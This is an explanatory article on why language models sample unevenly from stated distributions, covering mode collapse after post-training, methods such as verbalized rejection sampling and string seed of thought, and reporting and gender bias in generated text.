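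Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical questions each, one per call, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. None of the models did so. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A, so a student could get more than half of its questions right by always choosing C.

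## Why a model can describe a distribution it cannot sample from

Jang and colleagues investigated why GPT-4o can describe a distribution but not sample from it. They asked it for one random choice per call and made 200 calls for each kind of choice. For most kinds, they repeated the test with the model's most frequent answer banned.

| Request | Favourite | Share | Favourite after the ban | Share |
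|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 37 | 52% |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 3 | 71% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | K | 16% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | not tested | – |

Jang and colleagues take GPT-4o's move from 42 to 37 as a sign that the problem isn't tied to one number. But deleting 42 and rescaling the other probabilities would have had the same effect if the model had originally returned 37 in about 12% of calls, so the test mainly shows that the remaining probabilities are uneven too.

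GPT-4o did no better when the prompt stated the odds. In each of six lotteries, it gave the same answer in at least 94% of calls. When asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, it returned 1 every time. The stated odds did affect which answer it repeated. It always returned A when A had a 70% chance and B had 30%, and always returned B when Jang and colleagues swapped the odds.

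Stating the 70/30 odds in the prompt also made the model's output more lopsided. Without the odds, the gap between its scores for A and B was 6.5, which makes A about 665 times as likely as B. Adding them widened the gap to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to one. Sampling at 70/30 from those scores would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

### Describing the odds and working through a draw

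Jang and colleagues tried seven prompts meant to correct GPT-4o's draws from five lotteries, including a fair coin. Some prompts told the model how lopsided its earlier answers had been, and one gave it 20 example draws. The average total variation distance was 0.52 for the plain request and between 0.43 and 0.52 for the corrective prompts. It fell to 0.03, about what chance alone would produce, when they asked the model for a list of 20 draws, or asked it for the probabilities and used ordinary software to make the draws.

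The prompt already contained the odds, so describing them required little knowledge. GPT-4o's lists weren't random, because it wrote almost the same one in the same order each time. To match the odds of the 70/30 lottery, a list of 20 draws needs 14 As and 6 Bs, which a model can get right by counting. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the original errors fully returned.

A model that always gives its best answer will do well at describing a distribution, because a description has one right answer. But if it also gives its best answer each time it is asked to draw a sample, its outputs will not match the distribution's frequencies.

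One of the corrective prompts had GPT-4o reason through an algorithm in which it made up a number u between 0 and 1 and returned the option whose range contained u. In the 70/30 lottery, A covers the range up to 0.7, but the model's values of u weren't random. They all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the model followed the algorithm correctly every time and always returned A. In two five-way lotteries, the model mostly didn't use the number it had written, and its answer matched u in only 37.5% and 20% of calls.

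Survey questions are a better test of knowledge, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from Pew's results by 0.46 on average, while the distributions GPT-4o gave when asked for them in a single request differed by 0.22. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question didn't help. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's described distributions were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than the pooled answers were.

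In repeated tests, 57 of 100 persona-question combinations produced the same answer in all 50 calls. This is wrong if the persona stands for everyone who shares those six traits, because such people disagree, but it may be reasonable if the persona stands for one person, who might also answer consistently.

Five other models showed the same gap to varying degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 returned its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time, but its answers covered 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from uniform random sampling. But when writing lists, all five closely matched the stated odds.

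### Favourite numbers in the training text

One possible explanation is that models learn people's favourite numbers from text, which contains few records of fair draws. If this were the whole explanation, base models would have equally strong favourites, because they learn only from text.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested this on 15 pairs of base and post-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. He calculated the probability of each number directly, so his results contain no sampling error. When the models chose a number from 1 to 30, every post-trained model was further from an even spread than its base model. The median distance was about 0.20 for base models and 0.74 for post-trained ones.

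Some favourites appear before post-training. For example, 7 was the most likely choice from 1 to 10 in 11 of 16 base models. Other biases appear only afterwards. When choosing from 1 to 100, base models picked multiples of ten about as often as a uniform choice would, while post-trained models almost never picked them. A base model's favourite also doesn't reliably predict the post-trained version's. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17, with a probability of 18%, but the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99%.

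Pretraining text can therefore explain some of the preferences but not their strength. Human habits could also enter through the post-training data, but Ansari couldn't check this because the developers of these models haven't published all of that data.

### Separate calls with no memory

Each call in these tests starts from the same prompt, which doesn't include the model's other answers, so the model can't adjust for having already returned 42 many times. *B-score* (2025) tested whether this matters by keeping earlier answers in the conversation. In separate conversations, models often chose one of four equally good options more than half the time. GPT-4o's bias fell substantially when the conversation included its previous choices.

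A fair draw doesn't require memory, because the sampling software supplies new randomness on every call. Some base models come close to a fair draw without it. Ansari found that the numbers sampled from OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were only 0.063 from an even spread over 1 to 30.

Varying the prompt helps only if the changes affect the model's choice. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the question between calls, which reduced the distance to Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation or an opening phrase made almost no difference. Some of the added variety was realistic, since the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans moved closer to those in Pew's data.

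### Rewards for single replies

Post-training often rewards replies one at a time, which can cause mode collapse, where a model's samples concentrate on one or a few outputs even though many are valid. Suppose a model answers heads with probability h and tails otherwise, and heads earns a reward of r₁ and tails a reward of r₂. The average reward is h·r₁ + (1 − h)·r₂. If r₁ is even slightly larger than r₂, the average is highest when h is 1.

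Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the base model in this example. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability for reply y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/p(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Since the probabilities must sum to one, we add a constant λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

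r(y) − β(ln(π(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives a distribution proportional to p(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so training multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the base model gives heads and tails equal probability, heads earns 0.1 more reward, and β is 0.05. The odds of heads are then exp(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives heads about 88% of the time. It would give heads about 52% of the time if β were 1, and about 99% if β were 0.02.

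The same reward difference has much less effect when there are many options. If the base model gives the numbers 1 to 100 equal probability and 42 earns 0.1 more reward than the rest, the probability of 42 rises only to about 7% at a β of 0.05. Raising it to GPT-4o's 78% would take a reward difference of about 0.29, unless the base model already favoured 42.

If all replies earn the same reward, the formula leaves the base model's odds unchanged. Collapse therefore requires either a difference in reward, such as raters' slight preference for familiar answers, or a base model that already favours some replies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with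 common settings, such as a weak penalty, even the optimal model tends to concentrate its probability on a few replies.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a weak penalty for departing from the base model can cause collapse even when all valid replies earn the same reward. Suppose a base model gives heads 49% of the time, tails 49% and nonsense 2%, and any readable flip earns a reward of 1. The ideal result is an even split without nonsense. But suppose training can only find a model that always gives heads. The average reward rises from 0.98 to 1, but the penalty is β × ln(1/0.49), or about 0.71β. Always giving heads therefore scores better than the base model when β is below about 0.028.

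### Base models and their post-trained versions

If post-training causes the collapse, base models should sample better than the assistants made from them. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1's base models with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model produced 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The base models slightly favoured 7, but the post-trained models deviated from a uniform distribution by roughly ten times as much or more.

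When writing ten integers in one reply, the post-trained models most often repeated none, which happens in about 0.15% of fair sequences. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a fair process does.

The post-trained models also lost games because they were predictable. The larger base model won 34% of rounds of rock-paper-scissors and lost 49% against a program that could read its probabilities, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a small poetry contest, human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics but never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality. Rewards based on such preferences could therefore lead models to write a narrower range of poems.

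Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested smaller models on five lotteries. The average distance from the stated odds rose from 0.19 to 0.34 after post-training for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. There were exceptions, such as a 70/30 lottery that the post-trained Llama matched better than its base model did. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of further tokens without instructions did slightly better than its base model, so more training isn't harmful in itself.

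In this comparison, the base models' prompts included three example questions with answers, while the assistants' prompts included none. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of post-training's weight change they added to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and reached 0.52 with 1.25 times the change.

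Rewards can't be the only cause. OLMo-2's distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32 during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies and uses no rewards. It rose further to 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Mistral's publicly described post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning alone, yet its draws also got worse. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, so it could teach the right odds if the examples reflected them, but examples written to show a good answer probably don't.

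Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the training examples strongly affect output diversity. Across 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning for several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

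| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models and lost most of its variety straight away. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on examples from more sources restored some of the lost variety. Turning off the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore it.

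Reinforcement learning did little damage here, even though the Think version's training had no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Without that penalty, the formula's optimum would put all the probability on the replies with the highest reward. Training probably stopped well short of that optimum, and many different replies could earn the same reward.

A model's replies can become less varied without becoming worse calibrated, because some of the lost replies were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct replies, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions.

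The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. On part of the MMLU exam, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 before reinforcement learning to 0.074 after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also found that post-trained Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons.

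These results concern confidence calibration, not fair draws, and training can affect the two differently. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of a Mistral model and found that the one trained on preference pairs was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better. In Jang and colleagues' lotteries, supervised fine-tuning alone made the draws worse.

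### Inability or a misread request

These experiments don't fully distinguish between a model that can't sample at random and one that doesn't interpret the prompt as a request to sample. GPT-4o may interpret "A with 70% probability, B with 30%" as evidence that A is the right answer. This would explain why it always returned A and why stating the odds made it more certain. It wouldn't explain the bias in coin flips or in numbers from 1 to 5, where the prompt makes no answer more likely than another.

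The corrective prompts give mixed evidence on whether the model misreads the request. For numbers from 1 to 5, telling GPT-4o about its lopsided answers made the request hard to misread but only reduced the distance from 0.74 to 0.66. For the fair coin, telling the model to imagine a draw silently, step by step, reduced the distance from 0.48 to 0.11, so at least part of the coin bias depends on wording. However, such a prompt might only make tails more likely, without leading the model to treat the request as a draw.

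The test with the written algorithm is more informative. In the 70/30 lottery, GPT-4o went through all the steps of a draw, so it failed because the numbers it invented clustered near the middle, not because it misinterpreted the request. In the five-way lotteries, it mostly didn't use the numbers it invented, so either explanation is possible.

Comparing base and post-trained models doesn't settle the question, because post-training could change both how a model reads a request and the probabilities it gives to the answers. The post-training stages also build on one another, so the OLMo-2 results don't show what preference training or reinforcement learning would do alone. Most of the matched pairs have at most 8 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models without access to their base versions.

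## Methods that bring samples closer to the target

The most reliable way to draw fairly from a stated lottery is to use ordinary software. A random-number generator produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlike the ones GPT-4o made up when it reasoned through a draw. A program then always returns the outcome whose range contains the number.

Jang and colleagues got accurate draws this way after asking GPT-4o for the odds in a single call, and they could make more draws without calling the model again.

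The program needs a list of outcomes and their probabilities. A request for a random city doesn't state a distribution, and Baldelli and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the valid answers in advance. The program also reproduces any error in the probabilities it receives. If a model estimates that 40% of people hold an opinion that 60% actually hold, the program will sample that opinion about 40% of the time.

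### Verbalized rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a classical method for turning draws from a distribution that is easy to sample from into draws from a harder one. Suppose the target is 70% heads and the proposals come from a fair coin. Heads should be 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as common as in the proposals, and tails 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as common. An acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so we divide both ratios by the larger one, 1.4. We then accept every head and 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of tails. Out of 100 proposals, we keep about 50 heads and 21 tails, which is about 70% heads.

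In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models decide whether to accept each proposed sample. Ordinary software flips a fair coin, and the prompt gives the model the result along with descriptions of the target and proposal distributions. The model reasons in words, then answers T to accept or F to reject. After a rejection, the software flips again.

The experiment tested four models on 101 targets, from 0% to 100%, with 100 accepted samples for each. It also tested four ways of wording the odds. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target.

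| Model | Direct draws | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A perfect sampler would score about 0.03 with 100 samples per target, so three of the models came fairly close. Changing the wording of a direct request helped less. Llama's error fell from 0.25, when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, to 0.12 with the best wording. The best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning before a direct draw didn't reliably help.

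The improvement is surprising because the model still has to accept 43% of tails at random, and models make random choices badly. Xiao and colleagues read Llama's reasoning and found that it often left out the division by the larger ratio. A model that makes this mistake accepts 60% of tails instead of 43%, so out of 100 proposals it keeps 50 heads and 30 tails, or 62.5% heads. That is 7.5 percentage points below the 70% target, although the acceptance rate is wrong by 17 points. The same 17-point error in a direct draw would give 53% or 87% heads.

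The error shrinks because the models almost always accepted the outcome that they should always accept, so their bias affected only the other one. Let p be the target probability of heads, at least one half, and let e be the error in the acceptance rate for tails. If the model accepts every head, the final error, ignoring sign, is p²e/(1 + pe). This is always smaller than e, but only slightly smaller at a target of 95%. Xiao and colleagues prove a more conservative worst-case bound, which guarantees an improvement over a direct draw with the same bias only if that bias is below 43 points for a 70% target, or about 5 points for a 95% target.

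The wording of the prompt explains part of the gain. To measure its effect, Xiao and colleagues gave each model a proposed sample of 1 every time and compared how often the model accepted it with how often it should have. Llama's average error on these decisions was 0.12, lower than the error of its direct draws. GPT-4.1-nano's was 0.26, higher than that of its direct draws, yet the full method still roughly halved its error, which is good evidence that the algorithm itself helps.

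Telling the models to calculate the acceptance probability correctly made the results worse. One of Llama's replies suggests a reason. The model correctly calculated that it should accept a 0 one time in three, wrote that it had no random-number generator, and rejected the 0 because one third is less than one half. If it did this every time, 100% of the accepted samples would be 1s, instead of the target 75%.

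The method also becomes less effective as the number of outcomes grows. When the task was to report the number of heads, it cut Llama's error by about 60% for one flip but only 33% for five. The number of proposals needed can also grow. If the accept decisions are accurate, a single flip takes at most two proposals from a fair coin on average. Each accepted sample takes about 19 if the target is the number of heads in five flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and the proposals still come from a fair coin.

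Software that can flip a fair coin to make the proposals could also flip the biased coin directly. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external sampler is better where one is available. They intend their method for systems that can't run code, and suggest that such a system could make half of the proposals heads and half tails.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model write several answers and a probability for each. Software can then pick an answer according to those probabilities. The user doesn't have to list the options or state their odds.

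Zhang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. We can add this preference to the earlier formula for post-training with a penalty, where p(y) is the base model's probability for reply y. If raters reward a reply's quality plus α ln p(y), the trained model's distribution is proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β),

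where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is four times β, training raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so the first joke's share rises to 92% and the last one's falls to 1%. Even a slight preference for typical text can have this effect if the penalty is weak.

On this account, asking for a list helps because it changes what a typical reply looks like. A typical reply to a request for one joke is a famous joke, while a typical reply to a request for five contains five different jokes. Jang and colleagues' results on lotteries are consistent with this. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training made single draws worse but lowered the average error of 20-answer lists from 0.08 to 0.06. However, typicality bias can't be the only cause of collapse, since supervised fine-tuning also made draws worse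 without using any ratings.

The samples can only be as accurate as the model's estimates. On Jang and colleagues' 100 survey questions, verbalized sampling differed from the real answers by 0.23 on average, about the same as asking GPT-4o for the distribution.

GPT-4o wrote its lists in almost the same order every time, so a program that always took the first answer would reproduce the original collapse. Choosing a random position in the list avoids this. The list also has to be long enough to reflect the target probabilities. When the target was an even spread over 1 to 5, lists of two answers were still 0.24 away from it, while lists of five matched it.

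Software that picks from a model's list of answers can't pick one the model left out. If the model lists the same five cities in every call, the user will never see a sixth.

### Rewording the request

A developer can also vary the prompt between calls. If a model always picks the third option, shuffling the options gives each one an equal chance. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) combined shuffling with 50 paraphrases of the prompt. This worked well for DeepSeek-R1 when the options were equally likely, but less well when one was more likely than the rest. Shuffling spreads a preference for a position evenly across the options, so it can't produce a 75/25 split by itself.

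Paraphrasing a question also adds variety when there are no options to shuffle. Jang and colleagues asked four small models open-ended questions, such as which city a respondent lives in, in ten different wordings. This raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats compared with a single wording, while changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01. The questions had no target distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether paraphrasing makes the frequencies more accurate.

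### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba's method, string seed of thought, has the model write a random string and calculate its choice from that string. To get heads 70% of the time, for example, a model could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by 10 and choose heads if the remainder is between 0 and 6. For the string "qZ4m", the codes 113, 90, 52 and 109 add up to 364, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is heads.

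The characters don't need to be evenly distributed, because adding their codes cancels much of the bias. Suppose each character has an odd code 85% of the time, as biased as GPT-4o's coin flips. If the characters are independent, the sum of ten codes is even with probability (1 + 0.7¹⁰)/2, or 51.4%. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for the remainder when the sum is divided by a number larger than 2. They also prove a result for characters that depend on each other, using a more elaborate calculation called a hash function. That proof requires every character to keep some minimum chance of appearing, whatever came before it.

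The table shows how closely five models matched the stated odds of two lotteries. One was a coin with a 30% chance of heads. The other had nine options, one with a 36% chance and the rest with 8% each. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of the model's distribution and the target from an equal mixture of the two. It is zero for a perfect match, and the figures in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

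| Model | Coin, plain request | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 | 297 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 | 138 | 18 |
| Ordinary random-number generator | 1.9 | – | 13.7 | – |

GPT-4o scored 117 on the plain coin request, the same score a model would get by always giving the more likely side. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning before they answer, came close to the random-number generator. The method also made a model's moves hard to exploit in rock-paper-scissors. Against ten pattern-detecting programs, a model using the method scored about zero on average, while a model told simply to choose at random lost more often than it won.

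The calculation can't create randomness that the string lacks, so a model that writes the same string in every call will make the same choice every time. A fresh string from outside software solves this problem, and supplying one in the prompt also improved DeepSeek-R1's choices. For uneven odds, however, the model's own strings worked better. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings that are easier for it to use.

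Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't do the calculation correctly. In one case, the larger QwQ-32B made biased choices because it used only part of a string whose opening was predictable. Baldelli and colleagues found the method unreliable across the models they tested. It also uses more tokens per answer than a plain request.

The method also works for requests without stated odds, because the string can guide any choice. On NoveltyBench, a test of how many different and useful answers a model gives to open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2 distinct answers out of eight with the string and 4.7 when told to be diverse. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.6 distinct answers, but the usefulness score was slightly higher than with the string.

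### Training on known distributions

Prompting methods add work to every call, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities once. In an early example from 2024, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that developed verbalized sampling) trained models to spread probability over many valid answers. Baldelli and colleagues extended this to a wide range of mathematical distributions, using prompts that name a distribution and its parameters and ask for one random number.

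They compared two training methods. The soft-target method calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the target is a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12, because four of the answers (1, 10, 11 and 12) start with 1. After that 1, the model should stop, write 0, write 1 or write 2 with equal probability. The hard-target method draws a number from the target distribution and trains the model to write it, using ordinary log loss. With enough draws, this teaches the model the same probabilities.

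Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. They measured how far the sampled numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target. Both methods reduced this error by a median factor of two to four, and the improvement carried over to new parameter settings and reworded prompts. The test distributions included one with four peaks, although no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. All the original models except the smallest still had larger errors than the trained ones, even with the best temperature for each prompt chosen after seeing the results.

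In Baldelli and colleagues' comparison, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 method improved three of the four models. Its next-token probabilities were still further from the targets than those from the newer methods, even though it trained for seven times as many steps. On Zhang and colleagues' own tasks, when neither approach had trained on the task being tested, each did better than the other on two of the four models.

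Training on numbers also changed how models chose words. When asked for things such as a random city, animal or name, Qwen3-14B gave a different answer in 49% of 100 calls after soft-target training, up from 11%. The share of different answers rose in eight of the 12 models but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. A model can still strongly favour one answer even when its answers become more varied. When Qwen3-14B was asked for a random day of the week, training lowered the probability of Wednesday from about 80% to about 40%, still nearly three times the fair share of one in seven.

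More varied answers are not always useful. After soft-target training, usefulness scores on NoveltyBench rose for eight models but fell from 3.8 to 2.2 for GPT-OSS-20B, even though its answers became more distinct. The same training spread the correct answers more evenly across positions in the medical exam questions that GPT-OSS-20B wrote, but many more of those questions were badly formatted.

Most models also scored lower on a combined test of other abilities, though some medium and large ones, including Qwen3-14B, improved. Scores fell most consistently in grade-school mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may make models less likely to work through problems. Soft-target training preserved or improved the prediction of ordinary text in 11 of the 12 models, so it doesn't simply flatten every probability.

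*Spectrum Tuning*, the 2025 study that compared the calibration of base and post-trained models, proposes training on a broader mix of tasks with many valid outputs, including people's preferences and numerical distributions. Such examples could teach a model frequencies that don't come from a mathematical formula, but the result depends on whether the examples represent the right population.

### Choosing a method

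The methods differ in what the user has to provide and in what each draw costs.

| Method | Must the user state the odds? | Are draws independent across calls? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External generator | Yes, unless a model estimates them | Yes | Almost nothing per draw |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | Yes | Yes, if the proposals are | One or more calls with reasoning per draw |
| Verbalized sampling | No | Yes, if software picks at random from each list | A longer reply, which can serve many draws |
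| String seed of thought | No | Yes, if each call has a fresh random string | A string and a calculation per draw |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, with ordinary random sampling | Training once, with a possible loss of other abilities |

Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator when someone can write the distribution down, because it takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and samples from the distribution exactly. For a request like one for a random city, a developer has to choose among the other methods and decide whether "random" means that every city is equally likely or that larger cities should come up more often.

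## Frequencies in text, in populations and in the world

A model that matches its training text can still generate events at the wrong rates, because people mostly write about what is unusual or important. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this gap between text and the world "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. A model with the same word frequencies would produce "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed".

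We can see how large the gap can be for accidents, because they have official figures. Gordon and Van Durme cite 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes (counting any event that damaged a plane) in the US in 2006, or about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash. But the web text mentioned plane crashes 604,000 times and motorcycle crashes 269,000 times. The comparison is rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

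Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. Writers leave out what readers already know, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also choose subjects that readers will find interesting. The phrase "won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

More text of the same kind repeats the same omissions, but a model can sometimes learn ordinary facts indirectly. For example, the sentence "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested large models such as GPT-3 on the typical colours of objects. Earlier research had found that smaller models amplified reporting bias. In this study, the largest models overcame some of it.

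Size helped less in a recent test of models that process both images and text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a very large collection of web images, describe where objects are relative to each other. Captions also rarely count objects, mention what is absent or say what happened before or after. On questions that required these skills, open models scored 54 percentage points below people on average, and neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to learn than words like "before" because black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, while the scenes before a game and before an exam look very different.

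That experiment tested skills, not the frequencies of events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) comes closer by examining forecasts of armed conflict. The behaviour of the two models it tested correlated with how much media attention a country received, which the study attributes to the models' training data. This is weaker evidence, because countries that receive more coverage may also differ in other ways.

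### Occupations in generated stories and images

Suppose 12% of nurses are men and a user requests 100 separate stories about a nurse. A model that matches the workforce will write about 12 male nurses, usually between 6 and 18, while a model that always picks the most likely option will write none. Lowering the first model's temperature to 0.5 would reduce its number of male nurses to about two.

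The invented figure is close to the real one in the US, where women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) compares pictures from Midjourney, an image generator, with the same labour statistics. When the prompt gave only the name of an occupation, Midjourney showed a woman for 11 of 67 occupations, including nurse and dental hygienist. Eight of those 11 have published figures, and in seven of the eight, the share of women is higher than the 47.1% among all US workers. Midjourney therefore amplified existing differences, at least for these occupations.

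Text models also tend to choose one sex for each occupation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek V3.1, which wrote 1,000. In the typical occupation, the more common sex made up all of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral-medium, 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini 2.5.

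In 27 of 164 combinations of occupation and model, most of the model's profiles were of the sex that is the minority in the workforce, usually women. Women are 23% of chefs in the US, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini made 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers women, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that efforts by the models' developers to reduce bias overcorrected in these cases. But the models strengthened the association of men with jobs such as truck driver and electrician.

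Gemini's racial labels came closest to the workforce in variety, with an average entropy of 1.26 bits, compared with 1.32 in the labour statistics. But a model can match the overall variety and still get each group's share wrong. Gemini described 99.9% of housekeepers as Hispanic, and all four models included almost no Black workers in many occupations.

Averaged across models and occupations, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low. Some of this difference is probably because a Hispanic worker can also count as White in the labour statistics, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The models gave fewer than 1% of workers more than one label.

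Stories show a stronger shift towards women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked each of ten models for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Typically, 65% to more than 80% of a model's main characters were women. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five.

Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most female to most male. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than to the actual share of women in each job, although the difference was small for GPT-4o. The models had raised the number of women in most occupations but still ordered those occupations by stereotype.

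Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the shift, because men were the main characters in 82% of stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training. That comparison is weak, since GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made a better comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, testing the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at successive stages of its training. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preference pairs and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time, the model would do so 76% of the time after reinforcement learning.

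In a preliminary test, the base version already wrote about women more often than labour statistics would imply in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so post-training can't be the whole cause in this model. The fine-tuning examples don't explain the increase, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations in the main test with men. The base model's prompt was also worded differently, which may account for some of the first increase. The later versions shared a prompt, but their estimates are too imprecise to show that each stage added to the shift.

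### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who simulate a survey have to find out how a model distributes its answers. One question in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. If the model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can label the answers A for yes and B for no and read the probability of each letter. If A has a probability of 1% and B 3%, the model's estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models may favour one letter, so Plečko and colleagues average the results over different orders of the answers.

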